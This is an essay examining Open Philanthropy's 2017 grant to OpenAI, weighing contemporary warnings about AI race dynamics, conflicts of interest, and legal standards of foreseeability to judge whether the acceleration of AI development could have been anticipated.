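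Open Philanthropy recorded one disagreement with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to this second view, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements, though it expected some in future. The earlier disagreement was mainly about who should have powerful AI, and only indirectly about how soon it would come.

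Two of the three sources listed on the page are OpenAI's own statements. The third is "Should AI Be Open?", a Slate Star Codex blog post that criticised OpenAI's founding strategy. So somebody at Open Philanthropy knew of the post before the page went up, although the citation doesn't show how seriously they took it.

The page doesn't mention acceleration, but the staff may still have discussed that worry and set it aside. Open Philanthropy warned that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking about the size of the grant, and OpenAI was going to see the text. However, the page does include a disagreement with OpenAI and some embarrassing personal details, so its author was willing to publish awkward facts. If a worry about acceleration had nearly stopped the grant, the page would probably show some trace of it.

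### The personal ties

Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant page.

These ties particularly affect the argument that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers for that judgment, and at least two of them worked at OpenAI. The advisers may well have been right, and almost anyone in the field would also have named DeepMind. But those at OpenAI were badly placed to judge whether their employer's work was dangerous, because people find it hard to believe that work they have chosen to do is a danger.

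Karnofsky had defended this kind of closeness in *Hits-based giving*. He argued that if he asked his friends to stand aside, he would lose the advice of some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and that a hits-based funder can't risk missing its few best chances. He accepted that such ties greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity. His precautions included looking for the best counterarguments and consulting staff who had no ties to the people involved. The grant page records conversations with safety organisations and other AI laboratories, but not what staff without ties thought or whether Karnofsky, who normally shared the final approval with Tuna, stepped aside for this grant.

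The ties also make it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy could not have known what OpenAI was planning. Open Philanthropy's executive director could easily have asked two OpenAI researchers how fast they expected to grow. But they might not have known. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had decided to scale much faster than it had planned, so in early 2017 the researchers could have honestly given him a reassuring answer that turned out to be wrong.

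### Had Open Philanthropy thought about speeding AI up?

At least eighteen months before the grant, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy had tried to work out whether faster progress towards advanced AI would make human extinction more or less likely, in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015). Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But if safe AI would protect humanity from other dangers, such as biological weapons, getting it sooner means fewer years of exposure to them.

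Beckstead took his figures from a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from AI, leaving 14 points for everything else. The other dangers, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.165 points a year, so getting safe AI a year sooner would remove that much risk. Beckstead then supposed, as an example, that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5. Each year of research lost would then add 0.125 points. This is less than the 0.165 points removed, so speeding AI up by a year would make extinction slightly less likely.

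The result depends heavily on that guess of 20 years. If 10 years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and speeding AI up would be harmful. The two effects balance if halving the risk takes about 15 years. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is compared with other risks. Brian Tomasik, a reader who thought the risk from AI was nearly ten times as large as all the others combined, commented that with his figures the model implied that AI should not be sped up.

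Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear. He had little confidence in the survey, and he listed many things that the model left out, including which country or organisation would get advanced AI first. Karnofsky, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who later ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, reviewed a draft. Anyone who agreed that acceleration could turn out good or bad overall had a reason to leave it out of the case for a grant, even if they expected the grant to cause some. But an unclear effect on human extinction is also a good reason to investigate further before spending $30 million, especially for a funder that had promised to consider the worst plausible case.

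In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. This is close to the worry that critics now have, but he gave different examples. His examples were that talk of AI risk could lead to exaggerated news stories and then to premature regulation, and that pushing research that leading AI scientists did not support could discredit the subject. He ended with six reservations about working on AI, none of which was that Open Philanthropy might speed AI up. Elsewhere in the post, he warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, and that rapid, unexpected progress would make the risks worse. But he counted slower AI development as one of the downsides of regulating too early, because he thought the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good.

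Karnofsky knew that racing was dangerous and that funders could do harm, but he did not connect the two. This was reasonable at the time, because he was planning to fund safety organisations, academic research, policy analysis and fellowships, which were unlikely to speed AI up much. When Open Philanthropy later decided to back a frontier laboratory, it needed a new list of possible harms, and it may have made one privately.

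The best evidence that Open Philanthropy considered the risks before making the grant comes from an event in June 2017, less than three months after the announcement. An audience member had heard concerns that OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, and asked whether Karnofsky shared them. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and said he had some concerns. (A contractor made the transcript, and GiveWell did not check all of it, so the exact words may be slightly off.) He said that Open Philanthropy had discussed the pros and cons extensively beforehand with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

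He also explained why he was less worried than others. He thought it misleading to picture, as many people did, a race between research that makes AI safe and research that makes it powerful, because he expected safety research to become easier as AI became more powerful. For the same reason, he doubted the value of doing ten years of pure safety research before AI itself made progress. He cared more about working with a leading laboratory and affecting its culture than about the balance between the two kinds of research.

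If early safety research is of little use, then losing a few early years does little harm. But this answers the worry about acceleration only if the lost years are early ones. A laboratory that speeds up AI throughout also shortens the last few years, when AI is powerful enough to study and, by Karnofsky's own argument, safety research is most useful. If transformative AI is now close, the race that critics blame on ChatGPT would be shortening those later years.

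The consultation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy funded both institutes. Karnofsky told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018) that practically everyone who advises a philanthropist has money from them or hopes to get some. The institutes may have objected strongly to the OpenAI grant, but they had a reason to be polite about it.

Dewey expressed a similar view to Karnofsky's in a talk later in 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He listed races between companies or governments as a serious danger, since time and money spent on safety can't be spent on racing. But when asked whether AI could be slowed down, he answered that Open Philanthropy had no good way to influence its speed, because so much money and pressure in the rest of society pushed it forward. He added that safety researchers need fairly capable systems to work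 on. He also noted that OpenAI and DeepMind could be competitors, and was encouraged that their safety teams had published research together.

Dewey's answer was about slowing AI down, and it works less well as an answer to the question about OpenAI. A funder that can't slow AI down might still speed it up, because slowing a whole field requires nearly everyone in it to cooperate, while one laboratory that pulls ahead might be enough to make the others hurry.

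On this evidence, Open Philanthropy considered the risk that OpenAI would advance AI too quickly and discounted it, for reasons that it could state and that some informed people rejected. But its public writing from 2015 to 2017 contains no sign that anyone asked whether its endorsement would help OpenAI recruit and raise money, or whether a stronger OpenAI would push its rivals to go faster. Open Philanthropy may have missed those risks, or it may have discussed them in documents it didn't publish.

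### The follow-up questions

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years. It listed three questions: whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought; whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, in talent and in its likelihood of making progress toward transformative AI; and how closely Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks.

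None of these would have identified acceleration as a problem. Under the second question, rapid progress at OpenAI would have counted in its favour.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever published the deeper review. Karnofsky's February 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours is a partial substitute. Asked whether he had contributed usefully on OpenAI's board, he declined to separate what he had done from what OpenAI had done, because he thought that would be inappropriate for a board member. This is a normal view for a director, but his answer left outsiders with no way to tell whether the partnership, which was the main reason for the grant, was working.

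On the second question, Karnofsky still saw OpenAI as one of a few labs with an outsized influence on how AI researchers think about safety. On the third, he believed that OpenAI's leaders were passionately committed to safety, but said they and Open Philanthropy had "plenty of disagreements" about what that meant. He was optimistic despite these disagreements. Eleven months earlier, Open Philanthropy had known of no clear ones.

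His test for renewing the grant was whether OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for AI safety. If it was, Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue, even if Open Philanthropy deserved none of the credit. The grant page had allowed for this, but it had also proposed asking whether the funder's involvement was tangibly helping. A funder that asked only whether OpenAI was on track could renew the grant without finding out whether the board seat had achieved anything.

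### Karnofsky's later account

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky about the risk that Open Philanthropy's grants could do harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Patel published the interview in January 2023, but they probably recorded it before ChatGPT came out, because Karnofsky still counted Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires interested in doing as much good as possible. He would hardly have done so after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. So the AI race of 2023 probably did not influence his answer, although he was recalling a decision more than five years old. Karnofsky said that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that this is not the only consideration. He said that OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in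 its place. He added that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Documents from 2017 confirm only the last of these as a reason for the grant. The argument that a worse company would have taken OpenAI's place appears neither on the grant page nor in his answer at the June event, so he may have thought of it later. His remark about time to prepare is also hard to reconcile with that answer, in which he called the idea of a race between safety and capabilities misleading. He may have changed his mind as AI advanced, or he may always have considered lost time a minor downside. Either way, the interview doesn't show that Open Philanthropy counted faster progress as a downside when it made the grant.

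By the time of the interview he also had a personal stake in how people judged OpenAI, since his wife was president of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours mentioned this conflict when introducing another interview with him. It is hard to tell whether he would have been biased for or against OpenAI, because the grant was his own decision but OpenAI now competed with his wife's company.

Karnofsky told Patel that he thought the grant dated from 2016, but the funder's record, Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), gives March 2017. Karnofsky may have misremembered, but Moskovitz also looked back at messages from 2016, so the two sides may have been negotiating by then. A reviewer with access to the file should check when Open Philanthropy committed to the grant, because a warning that appeared after that date could not have affected the decision, even if it came before the announcement.

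## The warnings on record, and how to weigh them

Three of the warnings that critics can cite against the OpenAI grant predate it, so they could have informed the decision. Two others are posts from April 2017, just after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. They came too late to affect the decision, but they show what an outsider could see from public information at the time, years before ChatGPT.

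### The race model of 2013

The oldest warning dates from October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

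How hard the teams compete depends on their enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

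s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n).

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle on s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%.

OpenAI already existed in March 2017, so the grant did not add a team. Another version of the model, in which all the teams know one another's skill, fits the grant better. The most skilled team then wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between the teams, capped at 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. If a grant helped the runner-up cut that lead to 0.4, the chance would rise to 60%. But if the grant also put somebody on the runner-up's board who halved the enmity, the chance would fall to 20%. Critics and defenders of the grant could both cite this model.

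Armstrong and colleagues named no laboratory and made no forecast. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. A reader at Open Philanthropy would have learned from the paper how a race can make AI dangerous, but not whether OpenAI was likely to cause such a race.

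### Warnings about open research

OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015 with a promise to make powerful AI available to everyone, so that no single company could control it. On 17 December the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this could be disastrous. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her. But if she publishes her results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a powerful AI while she is still testing hers.

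The argument assumes that AI will be hard to control and that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from much less capable than people to much more capable within weeks or months. Alexander thought both assumptions were probably true, but he gave no probability. He thought OpenAI's plan would make much more sense if AI improved slowly. He also hoped that the founders, several of whom knew the arguments about AI risk, understood something that he didn't. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was already intensifying, and OpenAI looked to him like a desperate response. So he saw the race as a cause of OpenAI as well as a possible result of it.

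A less prominent blog post, *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), followed on 26 December. It compared OpenAI's plan to letting everyone build nuclear bombs in the hope that the good people with bombs would outnumber the bad.

OpenAI's leaders knew of Alexander's essay almost at once. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed it to Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous", according to a court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told Musk that the essay was about a hard takeoff and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

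Hassabis ran a competitor and had an obvious reason to discourage OpenAI. The emails were also private, so they can't count as a warning to Open Philanthropy. OpenAI did not publish Sutskever's until March 2024, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported. The emails do suggest what Open Philanthropy might have heard if it had asked OpenAI about Alexander's argument. Sutskever's answer deals with careless people downloading OpenAI's work, but not with rivals speeding up to keep pace with OpenAI.

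The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, gave the most careful of the early warnings in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He asked separately whether openness would make advanced AI arrive sooner and whether it would make the race to build it closer. He thought a little more openness would change the pace of progress only modestly, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

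Bostrom worried more about a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader risks losing the lead by stopping. He gave the example of an AI that is ready except for six months of work on controlling it. A leader who does that work may lose to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because the leader needs a big lead to use the safe one and stay ahead.

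So before the grant, Bostrom's paper gave a funder good reason to worry about developers racing harder, but much less reason to worry about AI arriving sooner. It also contained a defence of OpenAI. If advanced AI was still far off, research that OpenAI published now would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous, so a laboratory could start open and close up later. That was also Sutskever's plan. However, Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory free to close up whenever it likes has not really committed itself to sharing powerful AI with everyone. He called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary".

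People in AI safety did not all agree with the warnings. In *Clopen AI* (3 August 2016), Krakovna described disagreement about openness both inside and outside the field. As a compromise, she argued that developers should share papers and data more freely than code, because others would find it hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone.

Open Philanthropy had ample opportunity to hear these arguments. Its grant page cites Alexander's essay, and Bostrom thanked Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, for comments on his paper. It also awarded almost $2 million to Bostrom's institute in the same month as the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

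But none of these writers discussed what a donation to OpenAI would do. Alexander and Bostrom were mainly worried about publishing research, and by March 2017 OpenAI had become more cautious in public about doing so, so Open Philanthropy could reasonably think that OpenAI had dealt with the main objection. It could have noticed, though, that a laboratory can keep its research secret and still race. The companies that rushed to compete with ChatGPT in 2023 mostly kept the workings of their best models secret.

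### Two posts that came too late

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, objected to the grant itself. Readers were commenting on his first post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, by 3 April 2017. In it he considered two possibilities. One was that OpenAI and DeepMind were doing research that would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. DeepMind had previously been well ahead of everyone else and could have taken its time over safety. Hoffman argued that having OpenAI as a close competitor made an arms race more likely and DeepMind itself more dangerous. A shrinking lead has the same effect in the 2013 model.

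Hoffman thought the other possibility, that OpenAI's research was not relevant to superintelligence, was more likely. If so, he feared that OpenAI would draw money, attention and talented people away from groups working directly on the long-term problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four other AI safety organisations combined, and it would take up a good deal of Holden Karnofsky's time. On 6 April Hoffman added that if OpenAI did not become one of a very few leading developers, it would probably slow down AI, and slow down AI safety even more. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a lot.

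The possibility Hoffman thought more likely now looks wrong, given OpenAI's later success. Today's accusation against the grant rests on the one he thought less likely, an arms race. He still deserves credit for describing it, because a funder should not ignore a disaster just because its chance is below 50%. But quoting only his passage on arms races makes him sound much surer of one than he was.

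Hoffman's second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), was online by 19 April. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI was supposed to have. Hoffman concluded from the same figure that the seat was expensive. If the money meant so little to OpenAI, he argued, OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

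One reader pointed out that the billion dollars was only a pledge and that $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend. That reader was right, since OpenAI received only about $137 million in donations in its first four years. Hoffman replied that if the money did matter, the grant was helping a harmful organisation to grow, so he objected in either case. His argument is fair, because OpenAI presumably gained something from the deal, but it doesn't show how much harm the grant would do.

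Another reader asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and was hiring all the people it wanted. A third said they knew of nobody who took OpenAI's safety work more seriously because of Open Philanthropy. Hoffman answered that he was thinking about the following year, when people deciding how to help with AI safety would see the grant as a recommendation. If other organisations funded by Open Philanthropy also kept quiet about OpenAI's problems, newcomers would assume that everybody agreed.

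Hoffman saw within weeks that the endorsement might matter more than the cash, a possibility the grant page doesn't discuss. But he expected the endorsement to lead people who wanted to make AI safer to put their efforts in the wrong place. He did not predict that it would help OpenAI build more powerful AI sooner. His posts were still useful because Open Philanthropy was paying the grant over three years and could consider them when deciding how Karnofsky should use the seat and whether to renew the funding.

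### What people answered at the time

Some of the replies to Hoffman came from people who worked on machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. One reader of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, had worked at a machine learning start-up. The staff had discussed superintelligence over lunch and thought it would be a serious problem one day. But their own systems struggled to understand ordinary language and keep track of a conversation, skills for which ChatGPT later became famous. None of the staff could imagine how solving those problems would suddenly produce a superintelligence. The reader admitted that people had underestimated AI before and been proved wrong.

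Another LessWrong reader reported that most machine learning researchers thought people who worried about superintelligence were cranks. A third argued that people concerned about AI risk were too impressed by one vivid story of disaster, and forgot that AI might also help cure diseases or prevent a financial crash. If Open Philanthropy had asked working engineers in early 2017 whether OpenAI was close to building anything dangerous, it would probably have heard mostly reassurance.

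Others accepted that a race was coming but doubted that OpenAI had much to do with it. Andrew Schreiber wrote on 3 April that DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, had done far more to start a race, because governments in Asia would not let themselves be humiliated again. Another of Hoffman's readers named four research groups older than OpenAI, at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and called the idea of a two-way race between OpenAI and DeepMind factually wrong. Hoffman accepted that he might have overestimated DeepMind but said that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

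Christiano replied on 4 April, speaking for himself. He agreed that having more developers makes coordination harder, but thought it nearly as plausible that a well-intentioned newcomer would improve matters. He asked whether someone who expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively would really leave AI to them and hope for the best. He also agreed that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment, the research he cared about most.

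Christiano worked at OpenAI, so he was not a neutral witness. But he and Dario Amodei had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and could have worked elsewhere. Their choice of OpenAI is some evidence that joining it looked sensible to informed people who took the risks seriously. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers who thought OpenAI was a bad idea would not have applied. Joining also doesn't imply approval of the original plan. Hoffman had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and found nobody who would defend OpenAI "as conceived", and one of his readers believed that safety-minded staff had already made OpenAI much less open than its name suggested.

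Two LessWrong readers did mention faster progress as a downside, and their comments come closest to today's accusation. One thought Gym and Universe, OpenAI's free software tools, had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI a little, though OpenAI might make up for this by spreading concern about safety. The other thought OpenAI would bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but expected its good influence on the culture of AI research to matter more.

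### Testing a warning

The first thing to check is when Bostrom's paper became public. An earlier version was available by 4 May 2016, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to it, and the journal published Bostrom (2017) online on 9 February 2017. The journal issue is dated May 2017, after the grant, so someone who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that Open Philanthropy could not have known about the paper when it made the grant.

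The wording of a warning can also change. In the copy of *Should AI Be Open?* dated December 2015, Alexander wrote that he thought the world was not one of slow progress and easy control, and that he was "terrified". In the current version on his own site, he only asks what would happen if the world were not like that, and he is "scared". A reviewer who read only the current version would underestimate how strongly he first put his warning. Open Philanthropy linked to an archived copy on the grant page, which should show the version it had in mind.

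Dated texts also let us check later claims about the past. After the emails came out, a commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* claimed that DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI. Hoffman said much the same in April 2017, so the claim is not pure hindsight. But Hoffman's readers disputed it immediately, and within days of OpenAI's launch, Alexander had described a race between several teams.

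A reviewer should also ask how the critic expected the harm to happen and whether critics now allege the same thing, because almost any bad outcome would seem to confirm a warning as vague as "OpenAI is dangerous." A stated probability helps too, because a funder should respond differently to a 2% risk than to a 40% risk, and because it prevents anyone from later claiming to have been surer than they were. Finally, a warning could affect the decision only if it reached the funder or if the funder could easily have found it.

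| Warning | Public by | How the harm would happen | Stated confidence | Link to the funder before the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | October 2013 | Rivals cut safety in order to win | None; a model without a forecast | Their institute was an Open Philanthropy grantee |
| Alexander | 17 December 2015 | Careless developers use published research | No number; assumes a hard takeoff | The grant page cites the essay |
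| Bostrom | 4 May 2016 | Openness makes the race too close for anyone to pause | "Tentative and preliminary" | Christiano commented on the paper |
| Hoffman, first post | 3 April 2017 | A race with DeepMind, or money and talent drawn away from safety | No number; thought the race less likely | Too late |
| Hoffman, second post | 19 April 2017 | Endorsement misleads people who want to help | No number | Too late |

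None of the five warnings gave a probability of harm, and only Hoffman's two posts are about the grant. A funder reading the older three would have had to work out whether $30 million and a board member would make the problem worse. An organisation about to make an unusually large grant could reasonably be expected to do that, though it takes more judgment than heeding a direct warning.

### How much one warning should count

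Even a warning that passes all these tests may be a false alarm, and its value depends on how often critics also warn about grants that turn out to be harmless. Suppose that 10% of grants do harm, that somebody warns about 60% of the harmful ones beforehand, and that somebody also warns about 30% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 grants, 100 do harm and 60 of those had a warning. The other 900 are harmless, and 270 of those had a warning too. The chance that a grant with a warning does harm is then

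60 ÷ (60 + 270) = 18%.

A grant without a warning has a 40 ÷ 670, or about 6%, chance of doing harm. A grant with a warning is about three times as likely to do harm, so a funder should look at it more closely. But about four out of five grants with a warning still do no harm. A funder that refused them all would avoid 60 harmful grants and turn down 270 harmless ones. Whether that is the right choice depends on how bad the harm is and how much good the harmless grants do.

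More selective critics deserve more attention. If a critic warns about 20% of harmful grants and 2% of harmless ones, the 1,000 grants produce 20 correct warnings and 18 false alarms, so a grant that draws a warning has a 53% chance of being harmful. A critic who objects to every grant catches all the harmful ones, but the chance of harm after an objection is still 10%, the same as for grants overall.

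Several warnings count for more than one, provided that the critics reached their views independently. In the original example, a warning is twice as common before a harmful grant as before a harmless one, so it doubles the odds of harm from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. Three independent warnings would raise them to 8 to 9, a 47% chance. The three warnings from before the OpenAI grant were not independent. Bostrom helped to write the first and wrote the third alone, and Alexander relied heavily on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the second. If Bostrom was wrong about how AI would develop, all three could be wrong. Hoffman's first post added a new criticism of the grant, but referred readers to Alexander and Bostrom for the argument about openness.

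### False alarms and selective memory

A reviewer can't work out a critic's false alarm rate from memory, because people remember correct warnings better than false alarms. After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it, but they have no such reason to look for predictions of disasters that never happened. Suppose that ten years later they remember all 60 correct warnings from the example but only one in ten of the 270 false alarms. Of the 87 warnings they remember, 69% were correct, although the true figure for all the warnings is 18%.

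The 2015 and 2017 discussions contain two false alarms of this sort, both of which seemed reasonable to serious people at the time. Alexander recalled that people had once been terrified that Microsoft would use its dominance in software to take over the internet, before Apple and Google overtook the company. A reader of Hoffman's post mentioned that the PlayStation 2 console had once been subject to export limits because its chips might have been useful for making cruise missiles.

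To judge critics such as Alexander and Hoffman fairly, a reviewer would have to list every warning they published before March 2017 about a particular organisation or technology, including the ones that nobody quotes any more. Some of those warnings could not yet be judged right or wrong. Alexander's was about what happens in a hard takeoff, so neither the race of 2023 nor a slower takeoff would settle whether he was right. The reviewer would have to treat reassurances the same way. Engineers have been right to dismiss fears about many other technologies, but people forget those cases too, and it is easy to laugh now at the engineers who thought in 2017 that powerful AI was far off.

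The reviewer should also decide where to look before starting to read. Alexander's essay alone drew 798 comments, and among that many, somebody is likely to have predicted almost anything. A comment that matches what OpenAI later did is weak evidence of what a funder could have foreseen, unless the reviewer also counts the comments that predicted something else.

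## How much foresight to require, and whether the acceleration was foreseeable

A funder that had read every warning published before March 2017 would have known that a race between AI laboratories could be dangerous, but not that OpenAI would release a chatbot in 2022 or that Google and Microsoft would hurry to compete with it. So whether Open Philanthropy could have foreseen acceleration depends partly on how exact a prediction a reviewer demands. Judges have had to settle the same question in accident cases, and a reviewer can start with their answers.

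### What courts expect people to foresee

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire about two days later and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled that foreseeing the fouling did not make them liable for the fire. Under the *Wagon Mound* rule, careless people are liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

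By that rule, a critic has to show that Open Philanthropy could foresee developers racing harder and neglecting safety, not just that it could foresee wasting $30 million. The race model of 2013 and Bostrom's paper on openness had both described that behavior. The result also depends on how broadly the critic describes the harm, since almost anyone could have foreseen "harm from AI" but nobody could have foreseen "a chatbot that alarms Google".

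The Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* concerns harm that happened in an unexpected way. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded. One of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was badly burned. In 1963 the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp would burn a child, even though no one could have foreseen the explosion.

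The early critics of OpenAI expected published research to cause trouble, but the race of 2023 began with a popular product whose makers kept its workings secret. Under *Hughes*, that difference would not excuse a funder if the harm was the one people had feared. It was the harm Bostrom feared, since he worried that close competitors could not risk pausing for safety. It is less clear that it was the harm Alexander feared, since he described a careless developer who downloads somebody else's work.

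Neither rule sets how likely the harm must be. The owners of ships at the wharf brought a second case over the Sydney fire. The evidence in that case suggested that a good engineer would have thought a fire possible but very unlikely, and the Privy Council this time held the operators of the ship that spilled the oil liable. A reasonable person may ignore a small risk if avoiding it is expensive, but stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owners had not pressed this evidence in the first case, because their own welders had kept working above the oil and would have shared the blame. A grant reviewer may also find that evidence was held back, since the organisations best placed to warn about OpenAI in 2017 depended on Open Philanthropy for money.

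The American judge Learned Hand turned the comparison of risk and cost into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

A 1% chance of losing $1 million justifies spending up to $10,000 to remove it. The most drastic precaution a funder can take is to refuse a grant, and the burden of refusing is all the good the grant might have done. Smaller precautions, such as asking OpenAI's staff a question or adding a condition to the agreement, have a much smaller burden, so even a slight risk of acceleration could justify them.

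Courts are far more lenient with company directors. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company, and don't second-guess a decision just because it lost money. Directors can lose this protection if they have a personal stake in a deal or decide carelessly. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found against the board of Trans Union, which had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive.

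Open Philanthropy would probably pass the test of having informed itself, because it had an approval process and had discussed the grant with two outside institutes. The personal ties are a bigger problem. Although Holden Karnofsky did not stand to profit from the grant, a court might well ask him to show that it was sound rather than presume that it was.

### How a grant differs from an accident

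A donor in court is usually the plaintiff. Brunson, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), says donors who dislike how an organisation uses their gift can normally only stop giving, unless the organisation lied to get the money. Elon Musk tried to prove such a lie in his case against OpenAI. The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But neither made findings about the substance of the allegations, as PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* points out, so the verdict doesn't show what a donor could have known in 2017.

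The business judgment rule suits a grant that fails without harming others. Shareholders choose to risk their money and can sell their shares, so it is reasonable to let directors gamble on their behalf. People who might suffer from an AI race never chose to back OpenAI. A funder that puts strangers at risk deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that risks only its own money. The rules for accidents are better suited to judging the risk to strangers.

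Those rules also have a gap, because the harm that critics allege could happen only if several companies chose to race, whereas oil burns without anyone deciding that it should. Courts are often reluctant to blame one person for what others freely chose to do. Open Philanthropy could hardly rely on that excuse, because it made the grant in order to change how other people behave. If it could hope that its influence would spread from OpenAI to other laboratories, it could also consider whether OpenAI's competitive pressure would spread to them.

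A sensible standard for a grant of this size combines *Hughes* with Hand's formula. The funder should have looked for kinds of harm that informed people had already described and estimated their rough odds, but it did not need to predict how the harm would happen. It should also have asked the questions that a $30 million donor could expect answers to.

### What was public, what was private and what had not happened

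Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* (2024) collects them. A reviewer can use them to separate what was public in March 2017, what Open Philanthropy could have learned by asking, and what the founders were keeping to themselves. Much of what now seems important had not yet happened, so Open Philanthropy could not have learned it by asking. The emails are a biased sample, since each side released what helped its case.

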